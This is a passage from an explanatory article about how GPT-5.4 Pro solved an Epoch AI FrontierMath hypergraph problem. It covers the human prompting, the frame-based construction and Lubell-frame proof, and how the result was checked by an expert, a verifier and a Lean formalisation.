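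*FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean*, which later built on the result, lists Barreto and Price as "prompters" of an informal proof by GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI similarly says they "elicited" the solution, and they have the option of coauthoring any resulting paper with Brian.

### Did they already know the answer?

The first prompt, read on its own, might seem suspiciously specific. The user asked for an improvement "already valid" for n = 15, and at exactly that value the model's construction has 44 vertices, one more than the old bound. The closing reminder could also look like a hint from someone who knew that the usual methods would fail.

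Epoch AI supplied the figure of 15, the request for a constant greater than 1, and the assumption that the statement is true. The user wrote "show that", implying that the model should not spend time trying to disprove the statement. This is useful information, but Epoch AI's prompt contains the same words, and Brian had estimated a 95 to 99 percent chance that the problem was solvable as stated.

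The reminder appears to be part of a stock prompt. A commenter in Hacker News' *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem* copied out the prompt that Price used for #1196, which has nearly the same opening and the same last sentence. It names "number theory and primitive sets" instead of "combinatorics" and asks for a "full unconditional proof or disproof". "Unconditional" makes sense there because number theorists often prove results by assuming some famous hypothesis. The word has little purpose in a request for a hypergraph construction, and it looks like a leftover from earlier use on number theory. Since #1196 came a month after the hypergraph problem, its prompt doesn't prove that the template already existed, but the word "unconditional" suggests that it did.

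The prompters knew about the conjecture by the time they asked about the constant, because they said so and linked to the paper. Their wording doesn't rule out that they also knew the construction, but it would be strange to hide that. An undergraduate and an amateur would have had to solve a problem that Brian thought would take an expert one to three months, and then credit a chatbot. They would also have had to pass the idea on to GPT-5.4 Pro, and the messages before the proof contain nothing that could have conveyed it.

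### What one conversation cannot show

Another commenter on Hacker News complained that the details of human involvement in AI mathematics "are always hazy". Someone replied that the full transcript was available in this case. That partly answers the complaint, but a transcript records only one conversation and leaves out several things.

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, list details that are usually missing when someone announces that AI has solved an open problem, including the number of attempts, the cost, the extent of human guidance, and how much of the solution already existed in the literature. They draw on a 2026 lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, who observed, "Successes are announced and failures are not." For the hypergraph problem, the published prompts show much of the human guidance but not the number of attempts.

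An archived version of Epoch AI's problem page lists GPT-5.2 Pro as failing all three versions of the task and Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model, as failing the full problem. In an earlier run by Epoch AI, GPT-5.4 Pro had solved none of the open problems. There is no public record of how often Price and Barreto tried before the conversation that worked, or whether they tried other problems from the set. Price's description of his habits suggests that he tries many problems and hears about few of them again. Adamczewski and Bloom call a list of announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator", since it leaves out the number of attempts.

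A single correct proof is enough to establish that the model could produce it. But the transcript doesn't show how often the model would succeed, and a model that succeeds in one of every two conversations is much more useful than one that succeeds in one of every 200.

A transcript may also leave out parts of the same conversation. ChatGPT lets users edit a message or ask for a new reply, and a printed conversation normally shows only the branch they kept. It also wouldn't show standing instructions that a user had saved for all chats. There is no sign that Price or Barreto used any of this to feed in mathematics, but readers can't rule it out from the published text. They also can't see what the model did between messages. The text includes the model's reports that it had run a search or checked every case for n = 15, but no record of the runs themselves.

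One Hacker News commenter suspected that the problem had been in the model's training data. It very likely was, since Brian and Larson's paper had been public since 2019, but that doesn't mean a solution was. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a range of possibilities, from copying a finished solution to recombining known techniques in a way that amounts to real research, and they warn that it can be hard to tell where a given result falls. It is also hard to rule out from a transcript that an equivalent construction already existed under another name in a neighbouring field. Brian, who knew the work on this problem as well as anyone, treated the solution as new and planned to write it up for publication.

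## How does the proof work?

GPT-5.4 Pro's proof follows Brian and Larson's basic method, but it joins any number of smaller witnesses instead of two, and many of the vertices it adds belong to only some of those witnesses. The resulting witness is at least 4 percent larger than the old one for every n from 15 onwards, and the gain approaches 39 percent as n grows.

### Restating the problem

For a set P of edges, let u(P) be the number of vertices that lie in exactly one edge of P. The model's first reply, in the transcript Epoch AI published, starts from the fact that a hypergraph has no partition larger than n exactly when u(P) ≤ n for every P. In a large witness, u(P) must be close to n for almost every P.

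The old construction often falls well short because the vertices in its trunk add nothing to u(P) once P contains two edges. For n = 16, the tree has 48 vertices and 16 edges, each a path of 16 vertices. Two paths share every vertex below the fork where they separate, so when P consists of two paths, u(P) depends only on which fork that is.

| Where the two paths separate | Pairs of edges | u(P) |
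|---|---|---|
| First fork | 64 | 16 |
| Second fork | 32 | 8 |
| Third fork | 16 | 4 |
| Last fork | 8 | 2 |

The average over all 120 pairs is 11⅓, but the rules would allow 16. This average has weight 1/2 in the upper-bound argument, so pairs alone account for 2⅓ of the roughly 6 vertices separating the tree from the upper bound at n = 16.

The remedy is to add vertices that belong to some of the smaller witnesses but not others, since these can still count when P contains several edges. But they also count in more situations, so adding them carelessly would push some u(P) above n. The model defined a frame to keep track of how many can be added.

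### What is a frame?

A frame is a small outer hypergraph with t edges, which the model calls meta-edges and numbers from 1 to t. Each meta-edge marks where a smaller witness will go. One can describe a vertex by listing the meta-edges that contain it, so a vertex {1,3} lies only in meta-edges 1 and 3.

Give each meta-edge i a budget n_i. The hypergraph F is an (n_1, ..., n_t)-frame if it meets two conditions:

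- For each i, exactly n_i vertices lie in meta-edge i alone.
- For every set T of meta-edges, let F[T] be what remains of F after deleting each vertex that lies in any meta-edge outside T. Then every choice Q of meta-edges from T has u(Q) ≤ the sum of the budgets in T, where u counts only vertices of F[T].

The old recipe is the case *t* = 2. If the budgets are *a* and *b*, with *a* ≤ *b*, the frame has *a* vertices labeled {1}, *b* labeled {2} and *a* labeled {1,2}.

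It is enough to check the second condition when T contains all the meta-edges. Suppose T is smaller and Q is a choice from it, and add to Q every meta-edge outside T. Everything that counted in F[T] still counts, and so do the n_i private vertices of each added meta-edge. So if the enlarged choice stays within the total budget, Q stays within the budget of T. A frame with four meta-edges therefore needs only 15 checks, one for each non-empty choice.

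Two frames on the same meta-edges can also be combined. Every count u(Q) becomes the sum of the two original counts, so the result is a frame whose budgets are the sums of the original budgets. The model uses this to scale a small pattern up to large n.

### The substitution lemma

For each i, choose a hypergraph H_i with no isolated vertices and no partition larger than n_i. Replace the n_i private vertices of meta-edge i with all of H_i, which becomes block i. For every other frame vertex, add one shared vertex that lies in every edge of the blocks whose indices are in that frame vertex. For example, the frame vertex {1,3} becomes a vertex that lies in every edge of blocks 1 and 3.

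By the substitution lemma, the combined hypergraph has no partition larger than n_1 + ... + n_t. To prove the lemma, we take any set P of the hypergraph's edges and look at how many come from each block.

Suppose P contains two or more edges from block i. At most n_i of the block's own vertices count, because H_i has no larger partition. The shared vertices attached to this block don't count, because each lies in all the block's edges and so in at least two edges of P.

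Let T be the set of remaining blocks. P contains at most one edge from each, and Q is the set of blocks in T from which it contains exactly one. An edge of H_i has at most n_i vertices, the number of private vertices that H_i replaced. A shared vertex counts only if all its blocks are in T and exactly one of them is in Q. The blocks in T and their shared vertices therefore contribute at most u(Q), calculated in F[T]. By the definition of a frame, u(Q) is at most the sum of the budgets in T.

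Adding the two contributions gives at most n_1 + ... + n_t, which proves the lemma. The definition needs the condition on T because blocks with two or more chosen edges may use their full share of this bound, so the other blocks must stay within their own combined share.

### A frame to check by hand

The smallest new frame has three meta-edges, each with a budget of 2. It has one vertex for each of the pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3}, and two for the triple {1,2,3}. By symmetry, only the number of chosen meta-edges matters.

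| Meta-edges chosen | Private vertices | Pair vertices | Triple vertices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The total budget is 6, so this is a frame, and every choice uses the budget completely.

The usual witness for n = 2 has three vertices and two edges. Inserting three copies gives 9 vertices, and the five shared vertices bring the total to 14. Here are the six edges, with 10, 11 and 12 as the pair vertices and 13 and 14 as the triple vertices:

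Block 1: {1,3,10,11,13,14}, {2,3,10,11,13,14}

Block 2: {4,6,10,12,13,14}, {5,6,10,12,13,14}

Block 3: {7,9,11,12,13,14}, {8,9,11,12,13,14}

All 63 non-empty choices of edges fall into nine kinds.

| Blocks with one edge chosen | Blocks with both chosen | Number of choices | u(P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 12 | 6 |
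| 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

No choice exceeds 6, so H(6) is at least 14. This bound is one more than the old recipe gives and matches the known value. The remaining waste comes from choices that take both edges of some block.

The same frame helps for larger n. Together, three copies of it have 15 shared vertices and a budget of 6 for each meta-edge. Inserting three 14-vertex witnesses for n = 6 gives 3 × 14 + 15 = 57 vertices for n = 18. The old tree has 53 and Jacob Page's construction has 56.

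### The four-part frame

The model's first reply used four meta-edges, each with a budget of 3. The frame has 13 shared vertices: one for each of the six pairs of meta-edges, one for each of the four triples, and three that belong to all four meta-edges. Checking that this is a frame takes only a short argument.

| Meta-edges chosen | Private | Pairs | Triples | All four | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
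| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Applying the old recipe twice also joins four witnesses. With the same budgets, it has 12 shared vertices: three in blocks 1 and 2, three in blocks 3 and 4, and six in all four blocks. Choosing one edge from block 1 and one from block 2 then gives at most 6, which is half the allowance. The new frame shares vertices evenly among all pairs and triples of blocks, which allows a thirteenth shared vertex.

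When n is not a multiple of 12, the model adds a small extra frame for the remainder. For n = 15, the budgets are 3, 4, 4 and 4. The basic frame covers 3 from each, and the extra frame adds two {2,3,4} vertices for the three leftover units, which brings the number of shared vertices to 15. The old witnesses for n = 3 and n = 4 have 5 and 8 vertices, so the result has 5 + 8 + 8 + 8 + 15 = 44 vertices.

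### From starting cases to every n

The first reply proved a gain of 57/56. *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean*, which builds on the model's later write-up, has the stronger bound

H(n) ≥ (26/25)·k_n for every n ≥ 15.

At n = 15, the right-hand side is 44.72. The number of vertices is a whole number, so H(15) is at least 45, compared with 43 from the old recipe.

Induction can prove a bound like this for every n from a finite set of starting cases. Suppose n is at least 60 and the bound holds for every number from 15 to n − 1. Write n = 4m + r, where r is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and use the four-part frame with budgets of m or m + 1. Each budget is at least 15, so by assumption each block can have at least 26/25 times as many vertices as the old recipe gives it. The remaining step is to compare the shared vertices.

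| n | Shared vertices in the old recipe | Extra shared vertices in the new one |
|---|---|---|
| 4m | 4m | ⌊m/3⌋ |
| 4m + 1 | 4m | ⌊(m + 1)/3⌋ |
| 4m + 2 | 4m + 1 | ⌊(m + 2)/3⌋ |
| 4m + 3 | 4m + 2 | ⌊m/3⌋ |

A factor of 26/25 requires the extra vertices to be at least 4 percent of the old ones. For m ≥ 15, they are more than 7 percent. The bound therefore holds for n as well, and repeating the argument extends it to every larger number.

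With this step, the starting cases are the 45 values of n from 15 to 59. The step has slack, so these cases determine how large the constant can be. The recurrence in the first reply gives enough vertices for the constant 26/25 at 29 of the 45 values. At the other 16 it falls short by one to three vertices, with the largest shortfalls at n = 31 and n = 32. The stronger theorem therefore needed better witnesses for small n, but the recurrence was good enough.

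A better witness for one small n improves the witnesses for many larger n, because the recurrence reuses it. For example, replacing the usual 16-vertex witness for n = 7 with Lauren Ostrea's 17-vertex one is enough to repair the cases n = 27 to 30, 55, 56 and 59. The three-part frame then handles n = 18, 19 and 20, with 57, 60 and 64 vertices. This leaves n = 15, 16, 17, 31, 32 and 33.

The Lean project may not have followed this route. Its description calls its starting cases a "finite bootstrap" and places them in the same file as the 26/25 bound. The witnesses in that file also give H(20) ≥ 65, which is better than Page's 64 but one short of the 66 that Epoch AI's single challenge required.

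### Lubell frames

The frames with three and four meta-edges both use the whole budget for every choice. The model's third reply extends this to any number t of meta-edges. The Lean project calls the result a Lubell frame, presumably after David Lubell, whose short proof of a classic theorem about families of sets uses similar weights.

Give every meta-edge the same budget w, so that n = tw. For every set of s meta-edges, with s at least 2, add

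w / C(t−1, s−1)

vertices that lie in exactly those meta-edges. Here C(t−1, s−1) is the number of ways to choose s − 1 things from t − 1, an entry in row t − 1 of Pascal's triangle. For t = 4 the row is 1, 3, 3, 1. With w = 3, this gives one vertex for each pair, one for each triple and three for the full set, which is the 13-vertex pattern from the first reply.

To check that this is a frame, choose any q of the meta-edges. A vertex counts if it lies in exactly one of them, together with some number j of the t − q meta-edges that were not chosen. There are q ways to pick the one and C(t−q, j) ways to pick the others. The total is therefore w·q times the sum

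C(t−q, 0)/C(t−1, 0) + C(t−q, 1)/C(t−1, 1) + ... + C(t−q, t−q)/C(t−1, t−q).

The model evaluates the sum with a standard identity, but we can also find it by picturing a shuffled deck of t − 1 cards, of which q − 1 are red and t − q are black. The term for j is the probability that the top j cards are all black. These probabilities add up to one more than the average number of black cards above the first red card. The red cards divide the deck into q stretches, each with an average of (t − q)/q black cards, so the sum is (t − q)/q + 1 = t/q.

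So every non-empty choice has u(Q) = w·q·(t/q) = wt = n, which means a Lubell frame has no waste. After the substitution, waste can arise only when several chosen edges come from the same block. Two random edges fall in the same block about half the time when t = 2 and about 1% of the time when t = 100.

The number of shared vertices is also simple. Altogether, the sets of s meta-edges contribute

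C(t, s)·w / C(t−1, s−1) = n/s

vertices. Adding up s = 2, 3, ..., t gives n(h_t − 1), where h_t = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/t. When w is a multiple of every number in the row of Pascal's triangle, the substitution lemma therefore gives

H(n) ≥ t·H(n/t) + n(h_t − 1).

The next step is to apply this repeatedly. Each round divides the block size by t, so it takes about log₂ n / log₂ t rounds to get down to small blocks. Every round adds about n(h_t − 1) shared vertices over all the blocks together. The result is

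H(n) ≥ ((h_t − 1)/log₂ t)·n log₂ n − O_t(n),

where O_t(n) stands for an error of at most some multiple of n, and the multiple may depend on t. The error comes mostly from rounding. If the budgets don't fit the frame exactly, one can leave the remainder as private vertices, which costs at most a fixed number of shared vertices for each join. There are never more than n joins, so the total loss stays proportional to n.

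### Why the constant reaches the conjectured value

Larger frames add more vertices per round but allow fewer rounds. Since k_n grows like ½ n log₂ n, the gain over the old recipe for large n is 2(h_t − 1)/log₂ t.

| Witnesses joined at once, t | Shared vertices added per round | Rounds, as a share of log₂ n | Gain over k_n for large n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50n | 1.00 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.83n | 0.63 | 1.05 |
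| 4 | 1.08n | 0.50 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 1.93n | 0.30 | 1.16 |
| 100 | 4.19n | 0.15 | 1.26 |
| 1,000 | 6.49n | 0.10 | 1.30 |
| Limit as t grows | | | 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.386 |

The limit follows because h_t is close to ln t + 0.58 for large t. The gain approaches this limit very slowly and is within 1 percent of it only when t exceeds 10^18.

For any fixed t, the error term grows like n and the main term grows like n log n, so the error becomes negligible for large n. H(n)/(n ln n) is therefore eventually at least (h_t − 1)/ln t minus an arbitrarily small amount. Choosing a large enough t brings (h_t − 1)/ln t as close to 1 as desired. Brian and Larson's upper bound also grows like n ln n, so H(n)/(n ln n) tends to 1.

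Counting vertices by degree, meaning the number of edges that contain them, also explains the factor of 1.386. When n is a power of two, the old tree has n vertices of degree 1, then n/2 of degree 2, n/2 of degree 4, n/2 of degree 8 and so on, but none of degree 3, 5, 6 or 7. A hypergraph that met the upper bound exactly would have n/d vertices of each degree d. Between one power of two and the next, those add up to about n ln 2, or 0.69n, whereas the tree has 0.5n. The ratio is 2 ln 2, or about 1.386. Page's layers had roughly the same sizes and mostly the same degrees as the tree's, so they didn't change the constant.

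This asymptotic result gives little information about the values of n that Epoch AI could test. A Lubell frame needs a whole number of vertices for every set of meta-edges, so it fits exactly only when n is a multiple of every number from 1 to t. The smallest such n is 12 for t = 4, 2,520 for t = 10, and about 7 × 10^40 for t = 100. Proving that the gain already holds at n = 15 therefore required separate work with small frames. The theorem also doesn't give exact values. For example, these bounds show only that H(15) is between 45 and 49.

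### What was new?

Brian had wondered about the general approach but thought it looked hard to work out. Joining witnesses recursively was his and Larson's method, and Page had already tried letting groups of edges overlap. But nobody had found a rule for how many vertices each combination of blocks should share and proved that it still holds when one inserts whole witnesses.

Brian told Epoch AI that the solution "eliminates an inefficiency in our lower-bound construction". The table for n = 16 shows this inefficiency because nearly half of all pairs of edges fall in the same half of the tree and give partitions of 8 or less. Joining more blocks makes such pairs rarer, and the weights ensure that the other choices lose nothing.

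His remark that the construction mirrors the upper bound is accurate in a fairly literal sense. The weights in the upper-bound proof are the reciprocals of a row of Pascal's triangle, and the frame uses reciprocals of the same kind to decide how many vertices to add. If fractions of a vertex were allowed, one could take n meta-edges with a budget of 1 each, and a single Lubell frame would then have

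n(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n)

vertices, exactly the upper bound. So their bound was already the right answer to the fractional version of the problem, and the difficulty lay in getting close to it with whole vertices. The recursion does this by using a frame of moderate size many times over.

Brian said he wanted to understand further why it works out so well. Symmetry seems to be part of the reason. A vertex corresponds to the set of edges that contain it, and a choice P is also a set of edges. The vertex counts toward u(P) when the two sets share exactly one edge, and swapping the sets doesn't change this condition. Weights that work for choices of edges in the upper bound can therefore work for vertices in the lower bound. This makes the weights look natural in hindsight, though Brian and Larson knew the upper-bound proof for years without finding the construction.

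### Was it an exhaustive search?

The proof uses the substitution lemma, the induction and the card-counting identity to establish a bound for every n. Checking examples cannot do this, however many are checked, and Brian's estimate for Epoch AI had already ruled out brute force at n = 15. One Hacker News commenter therefore misdescribed the proof in calling the result "trying every single solution until one works", or more or less an exhaustive search.

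The comment is partly true of the small pieces. Once someone has the idea of a frame with four meta-edges, searching for a good one is easy. There are 11 kinds of shared vertex and 1,144,066 ways to choose 13 of them, allowing repeats. Each choice needs 15 checks, so a laptop could check them all quickly. Some of the model's extra frames for remainders look like they came from such a search. The one for a remainder of 5, for example, has one vertex {1,2,3} and three vertices {1,2,3,4}, with no obvious pattern. The model's later witnesses for n from 15 to 25 did come from a search.

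But such a search is feasible only because the frame has reduced an enormous problem to a tiny one. Mathematicians often work this way, using a computer to find a small pattern once they know what kind to look for. The weights for general t cover infinitely many frames, so they can't have come from a search over examples alone, though the model may have guessed them from a few small cases.

The commenter may have meant, more loosely, that the model tried many approaches before one worked. That is possible, but the transcript doesn't show how many ideas the model discarded. Another commenter replied that humans solve hard problems the same way.

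## How was the solution checked and recorded as solved?

There were three ways to check GPT-5.4 Pro's solution. Epoch AI could run its verifier on the program, a mathematician could read the proof, and someone could translate the proof into Lean. By 23 March 2026, when Epoch AI announced the solution, Will Brian had confirmed it and the company Math Inc. had released a Lean version. Epoch AI hasn't said whether it also ran the verifier.

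### What could the verifier test?

Epoch AI hasn't published the values of n that its verifier tests, but any direct test essentially has to run the submitted function for some n, count the vertices of the resulting hypergraph and compare the total with k_n. It then has to count, for every set of edges, the vertices that lie in exactly one edge in the set. If any of these counts is greater than n, the hypergraph fails.

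A program can do each count quickly by keeping two strings of bits, one for vertices seen once and one for vertices seen more than once, and updating both in a few operations when it adds an edge. The full test takes much longer because every extra edge doubles the number of sets. The construction in the model's first reply always has exactly n edges, according to the transcript that Epoch AI published. The times below assume a laptop that handles 100 million sets of edges per second.

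| Number of edges | Non-empty sets of edges | Time for a direct test |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 32,767 | Under a thousandth of a second |
| 20 | About 1 million | A hundredth of a second |
| 30 | About 1 billion | 11 seconds |
| 38 | About 275 billion | 46 minutes |
| 100 | About 1.3 × 10^30 | 400 trillion years |

Epoch AI asked contributors for verifiers that finish within an hour, and a direct test could handle only about 38 edges in that time. A computer a thousand times faster would add only ten more.

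The prompt mentions larger values, because the submitted function must finish within ten minutes for every n up to 100. A verifier could run the function at n = 100, count the vertices and check that no single edge is too big. It could also test random sets of edges. Finding a set that gives a partition larger than 100 would prove the hypergraph wrong, but finding none would be only weak evidence that it is correct, because such sets might be extremely rare.

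Someone who knows the proof can check a large hypergraph without going through every set of its edges, by confirming that it consists of smaller witnesses joined by valid frames. But Epoch AI and Brian had to prepare the verifier before anyone had a solution, so they couldn't assume that answers would have this structure.

Testing particular values of n, however accurately, can't establish the full problem's claim that one constant c greater than 1 works for all n from 15 onwards. Suppose a verifier tests every n from 15 to 38. A program that beats k_n by a single vertex each time would pass, because the smallest of the 24 ratios of its vertex count to k_n is greater than 1 and could serve as c. But if the program never gained more than one vertex, that ratio would approach 1 as n grew, and no constant c greater than 1 would work for every n. Epoch AI had this sort of gap in mind when it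 warned about "verifier misspecification" in its launch post.

A test can still catch many mistakes, such as a bug in the program or an invalid frame. For n from 15 to 20, the recurrence in the first reply gives 44, 49, 51, 55, 58 and 62 vertices, compared with 43, 48, 50, 53, 56 and 60 for k_n. Checking all six hypergraphs means testing about two million sets of edges, so anyone who copies the program from the transcript can do it in a few seconds.

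### Did Epoch AI run it?

On its problem page and in its announcement, Epoch AI cites only Brian's confirmation and doesn't mention running the verifier on Barreto and Price's submission. It may well have done so, since the test is quick and the user had asked for the Python function in nearly the format the verifier required. Epoch AI also hasn't said which of the programs from the conversation it would have tested: the general function in the first reply, the special one for n from 15 to 25, or the code that came with the final report.

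Epoch AI says it didn't check whether the other models that later solved the problem could write a self-contained proof of the general result, so their credit seems to rest on their programs. An expert did confirm GPT-5.4 Pro's written proof, but there is no published record of its program's test.

### What did Brian confirm?

A mathematician can judge whether the argument covers every n, whether the idea is new, and whether it achieves what the question was meant to elicit, none of which can be determined from a test at n = 15. Brian was unusually well placed to judge these because he had worked on the bounds for years.

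In his published comments, he called the proof "an exciting solution to a problem I find very interesting" and said of the AI's approach, "Now I see that it works out perfectly." He also wrote that the matching lower and upper bounds "are quite good for Ramsey-theoretic problems". This suggests that he had looked beyond the model's first reply, whose lower bound doesn't match the upper one. The bounds match to leading order only later in the conversation, where the model reached the conjectured constant. So he appears to have endorsed this stronger result as well as the solution to the full problem.

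Epoch AI says only that Brian "confirmed" the solution. It hasn't said whether he worked from the transcript or the final report, whether he ran any code, or how long he took. The model's first reply left some routine calculations to the reader, and someone convinced by the main idea might skip them.

Brian also had a stake in the outcome, since Epoch AI pays its contributors and he planned to publish the solution himself. This probably isn't a serious problem, because an error would have embarrassed him more than anyone and the text has been public since the announcement. He was also confirming someone else's answer to a question he had repeatedly failed to solve, rather than defending a favourite result of his own.

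Greg Burnham of Epoch AI believed the solution was correct before Brian confirmed it, but Epoch AI names no mathematician besides Brian who went through the proof. It also doesn't report the opinion of Larson, who co-authored the conjecture. The people at Math Inc. must have studied the argument in some form to translate it into Lean, and their Lean version is the best independent evidence that the proof is correct.

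### What did Math Inc. check in Lean?

A human reader may accept "a direct check shows" because the claim looks plausible. In Lean, someone has to supply the check.

Math Inc. builds AI for this kind of translation. Its system, Gauss, produced a complete Lean version of Maryna Viazovska's proof about eight-dimensional space, according to Scientific American. In its description of the hypergraph project, the company doesn't say whether it used Gauss there too.

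The project is about 6,300 lines long, according to *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean*. It covers the lower bounds but not the upper bound.

| Statement | Checked in Lean? |
|---|---|
| The substitution theorem, which lets one insert small witnesses into a frame | Yes |
| H(n) ≥ (26/25)·k_n for every n ≥ 15 | Yes |
| The Lubell bound, H(n) ≥ ((h_t − 1)/log₂ t)·n log₂ n − O_t(n) for each fixed t ≥ 2 | Yes |
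| Brian and Larson's upper bound, H(n) < n ln n + γn + ½, where γ ≈ 0.577 | No |
| H(n)/(n ln n) tends to 1 | Only the lower half |

The first two rows are enough to settle the mathematics of the full problem, which asked only for a better lower bound. The conjecture also needs the upper bound, so the complete formula depends on both the Lean check and a proof that Brian and Larson published in a journal in 2021. A mistake in that older proof would reopen the conjecture, but it would not affect GPT-5.4 Pro's lower bound or its solution to the full problem.

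The project also contains a Python program in the form Epoch AI's prompt required. Math Inc. lists it separately from the Lean theorems and doesn't claim that Lean checks the code. A theorem that a good hypergraph exists for every n doesn't rule out a typo in the program meant to print it. Catching such an error requires testing the program's output, which the verifier does.

Epoch AI calls formalising a proof "essentially an entirely separate project" and gives the example of an OpenAI model's solution to the Erdős unit distance conjecture. The written proof was 18 pages, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because the argument relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalised. The hypergraph proof needs little beyond counting, induction and estimates of logarithms, which is probably why Math Inc. could release its formalised version so quickly.

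### Does the Lean theorem answer the right question?

Lean checks that a theorem follows from its definitions, but a person has to check that the definitions mean what Brian meant. That second check can be a bottleneck. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) looked at hundreds of mathematical preprints that OpenAI had released that October. Complete Lean proofs came with 42 percent of the results, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

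If a mistake in the definitions had made the theorem false, Math Inc. would probably have noticed, because no proof would have worked. Mistakes that make the theorem easier to prove are more dangerous, and two examples show how small they can be.

One concerns the fraction 26/25. Lean rounds down when it divides whole numbers, so 26/25 equals 1 if the code treats 26 and 25 as whole numbers. The theorem would then be only H(n) ≥ k_n, which Brian and Larson proved in 2019. A correct version has to use fractions or avoid division, as in 25·H(n) ≥ 26·k_n.

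The other concerns partitions. In the original problem, the chosen edges may overlap. If the formal definition instead required them to share no vertices, the edges {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4} and so on would never give a partition larger than 2, because every two of them share vertex 1. Adding more of these edges would then produce a witness of any size without any mathematical insight. Under the original definition, choosing all of them gives a partition that contains every vertex except vertex 1.

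Math Inc.'s plain-English description defines partitions and H(n) the same way Epoch AI and Brian do, and gives the same recursion for k_n. But Lean doesn't check the description, so a sceptical reader should also look at the code. This is much less work than reading the whole proof, because the reader needs only the statements of the main theorems and one file, `Basic.lean`, which defines hypergraphs, partitions, H and k.

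Two routine checks remain. Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, with a warning, and add their own assumptions. Anyone who compiles the project can have Lean list everything a given theorem assumes. Reservoir's *FrontierMathOpenHypergraphs* (2026), the project's entry in the public index of Lean packages, had no data on whether the code compiles and referred readers to the project's own automated tests. Math Inc. gives the commands for compiling it, so a reader with Lean installed can check the result independently.

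### Why does 65 count when the target was 66?

Math Inc. notes that its construction gives H(20) ≥ 65, one vertex short of the 66 in Epoch AI's single challenge. The single challenge and the full problem were separate tasks with different targets, so missing 66 does not mean the construction failed to solve the full problem.

The full problem didn't mention n = 20 or 66 vertices. Since k_20 is 60, a factor of 26/25 gives 62.4, so a construction at n = 20 needs only 63 vertices. The formalised construction has 65. An archived copy of the problem page shows that Epoch AI marked the full problem "Solved" for GPT-5.4 Pro and had no entry for the model under the single challenge.

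A solution for all n can fail at a particular n because the general method has to use the same few building blocks everywhere, whereas someone who cares only about n = 20 can use any trick that works there. Conversely, Page's hypergraphs beat those from GPT-5.4 Pro's first reply at n = 20 but fall behind them for large n.

The lower bound of 65 doesn't rule out 66. Brian and Larson's upper bound allows up to 71 vertices at n = 20, so these results show only that H(20) is from 65 to 71. Epoch AI has since removed the single challenge from its page and now asks only for "a general construction for all n".

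### How did Epoch AI record the solution?

The Lean package appeared ten days before the announcement, but the dates alone don't show that Epoch AI was waiting for it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early March | Epoch AI tests GPT-5.4 Pro on the open problems, and it solves none |
| By 11 March | Burnham says he believes a solution is correct and is waiting for Brian |
| 13 March | Math Inc. releases its Lean package |
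| 23 March | Epoch AI announces the solution and Brian's confirmation |
| July | Epoch AI publishes its rules for marking problems as solved |
| 31 July | Epoch AI removes the problem from the benchmark |
| 16 September | Epoch AI introduces a "human + AI" label |

Epoch AI didn't mention Lean in its announcement or on the problem page. Its staff may have known about the package, since Math Inc. built it around their problem, but they gave Brian's confirmation as the basis for the decision. It is also unclear how much of the Lean project existed on 13 March, the date of the only version that Reservoir lists. Math Inc.'s figure of 6,300 lines refers to the "current" development and may include later work.

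Under the rules it published in July, Epoch AI records on a problem's page when a verifier accepts an AI's answer. It raises the total on its headline chart only after a mathematician has confirmed the solution. People outside Epoch AI can email a solution in the required format, and staff will try to run the verifier promptly.

Combining the two checks this way is sensible because the verifier can screen many answers with little effort, and a mathematician has to look only at the ones that pass. But Epoch AI wrote these rules four months after it had marked the hypergraph problem as solved, so they aren't evidence of what it did in March. The announcement fits the second step, since it describes a mathematician confirming the solution before Epoch AI updated the tally to one solved problem. Nothing public shows whether the first step took place.

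Epoch AI also had to decide whether the AI deserved the credit. Its changelog shows that this became difficult once people started working more closely with models. In August 2026, Epoch AI credited humans with finding the polynomial of degree 23 because one of the authors had said it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI reasoning. The next day, it provisionally credited AI with solving a problem about a Hadamard matrix, a square array of 1s and −1s whose rows are perpendicular to each other. It relied on a report by an Anthropic researcher and said it would revise the decision if it learned that humans had contributed significantly to the core ideas.

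The "human + AI" label came a month later, for cases in which AI was instrumental but didn't solve the problem on its own. Epoch AI changed the status of several problems then, but the hypergraph problem is still labeled "Solved (AI)". This seems right, given that the model solved the full problem in its first reply. Epoch AI also had better evidence here than in the August cases, because it had the conversation and didn't have to rely on the participants' memories of who had thought of what.

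The announcement called the hypergraph solution the first, meaning the first that Epoch AI counted. An AI had already produced a solution to another problem in the benchmark, which people then elaborated. Epoch AI had decided that no solution to that problem would be publishable in its own right, and on 5 March it removed the problem and directed readers to the elaborated solution.

### Has anyone published a paper?

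Brian planned to write up the solution for publication, perhaps with further work that the AI's ideas had prompted. Epoch AI said that Barreto and Price could be coauthors "on any resulting papers" and that it would link to future work from the problem page. It did not extend the offer to Geby Jaff, who got a solution from a model shortly after they did. The announcement doesn't say whether Barreto and Price accepted, or how a paper would describe GPT-5.4 Pro's part in the work.

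As of 22 November 2026, the problem page had no link to a paper, and none seems to have appeared elsewhere. Eight months isn't long in mathematical publishing. Brian and Larson's original paper came out as a preprint in August 2019 and in the *European Journal of Combinatorics* in 2021. But mathematicians usually post a preprint well before a journal accepts the work, and there doesn't seem to be one for this proof. Brian may be waiting for the follow-on work, but he hasn't said so publicly.

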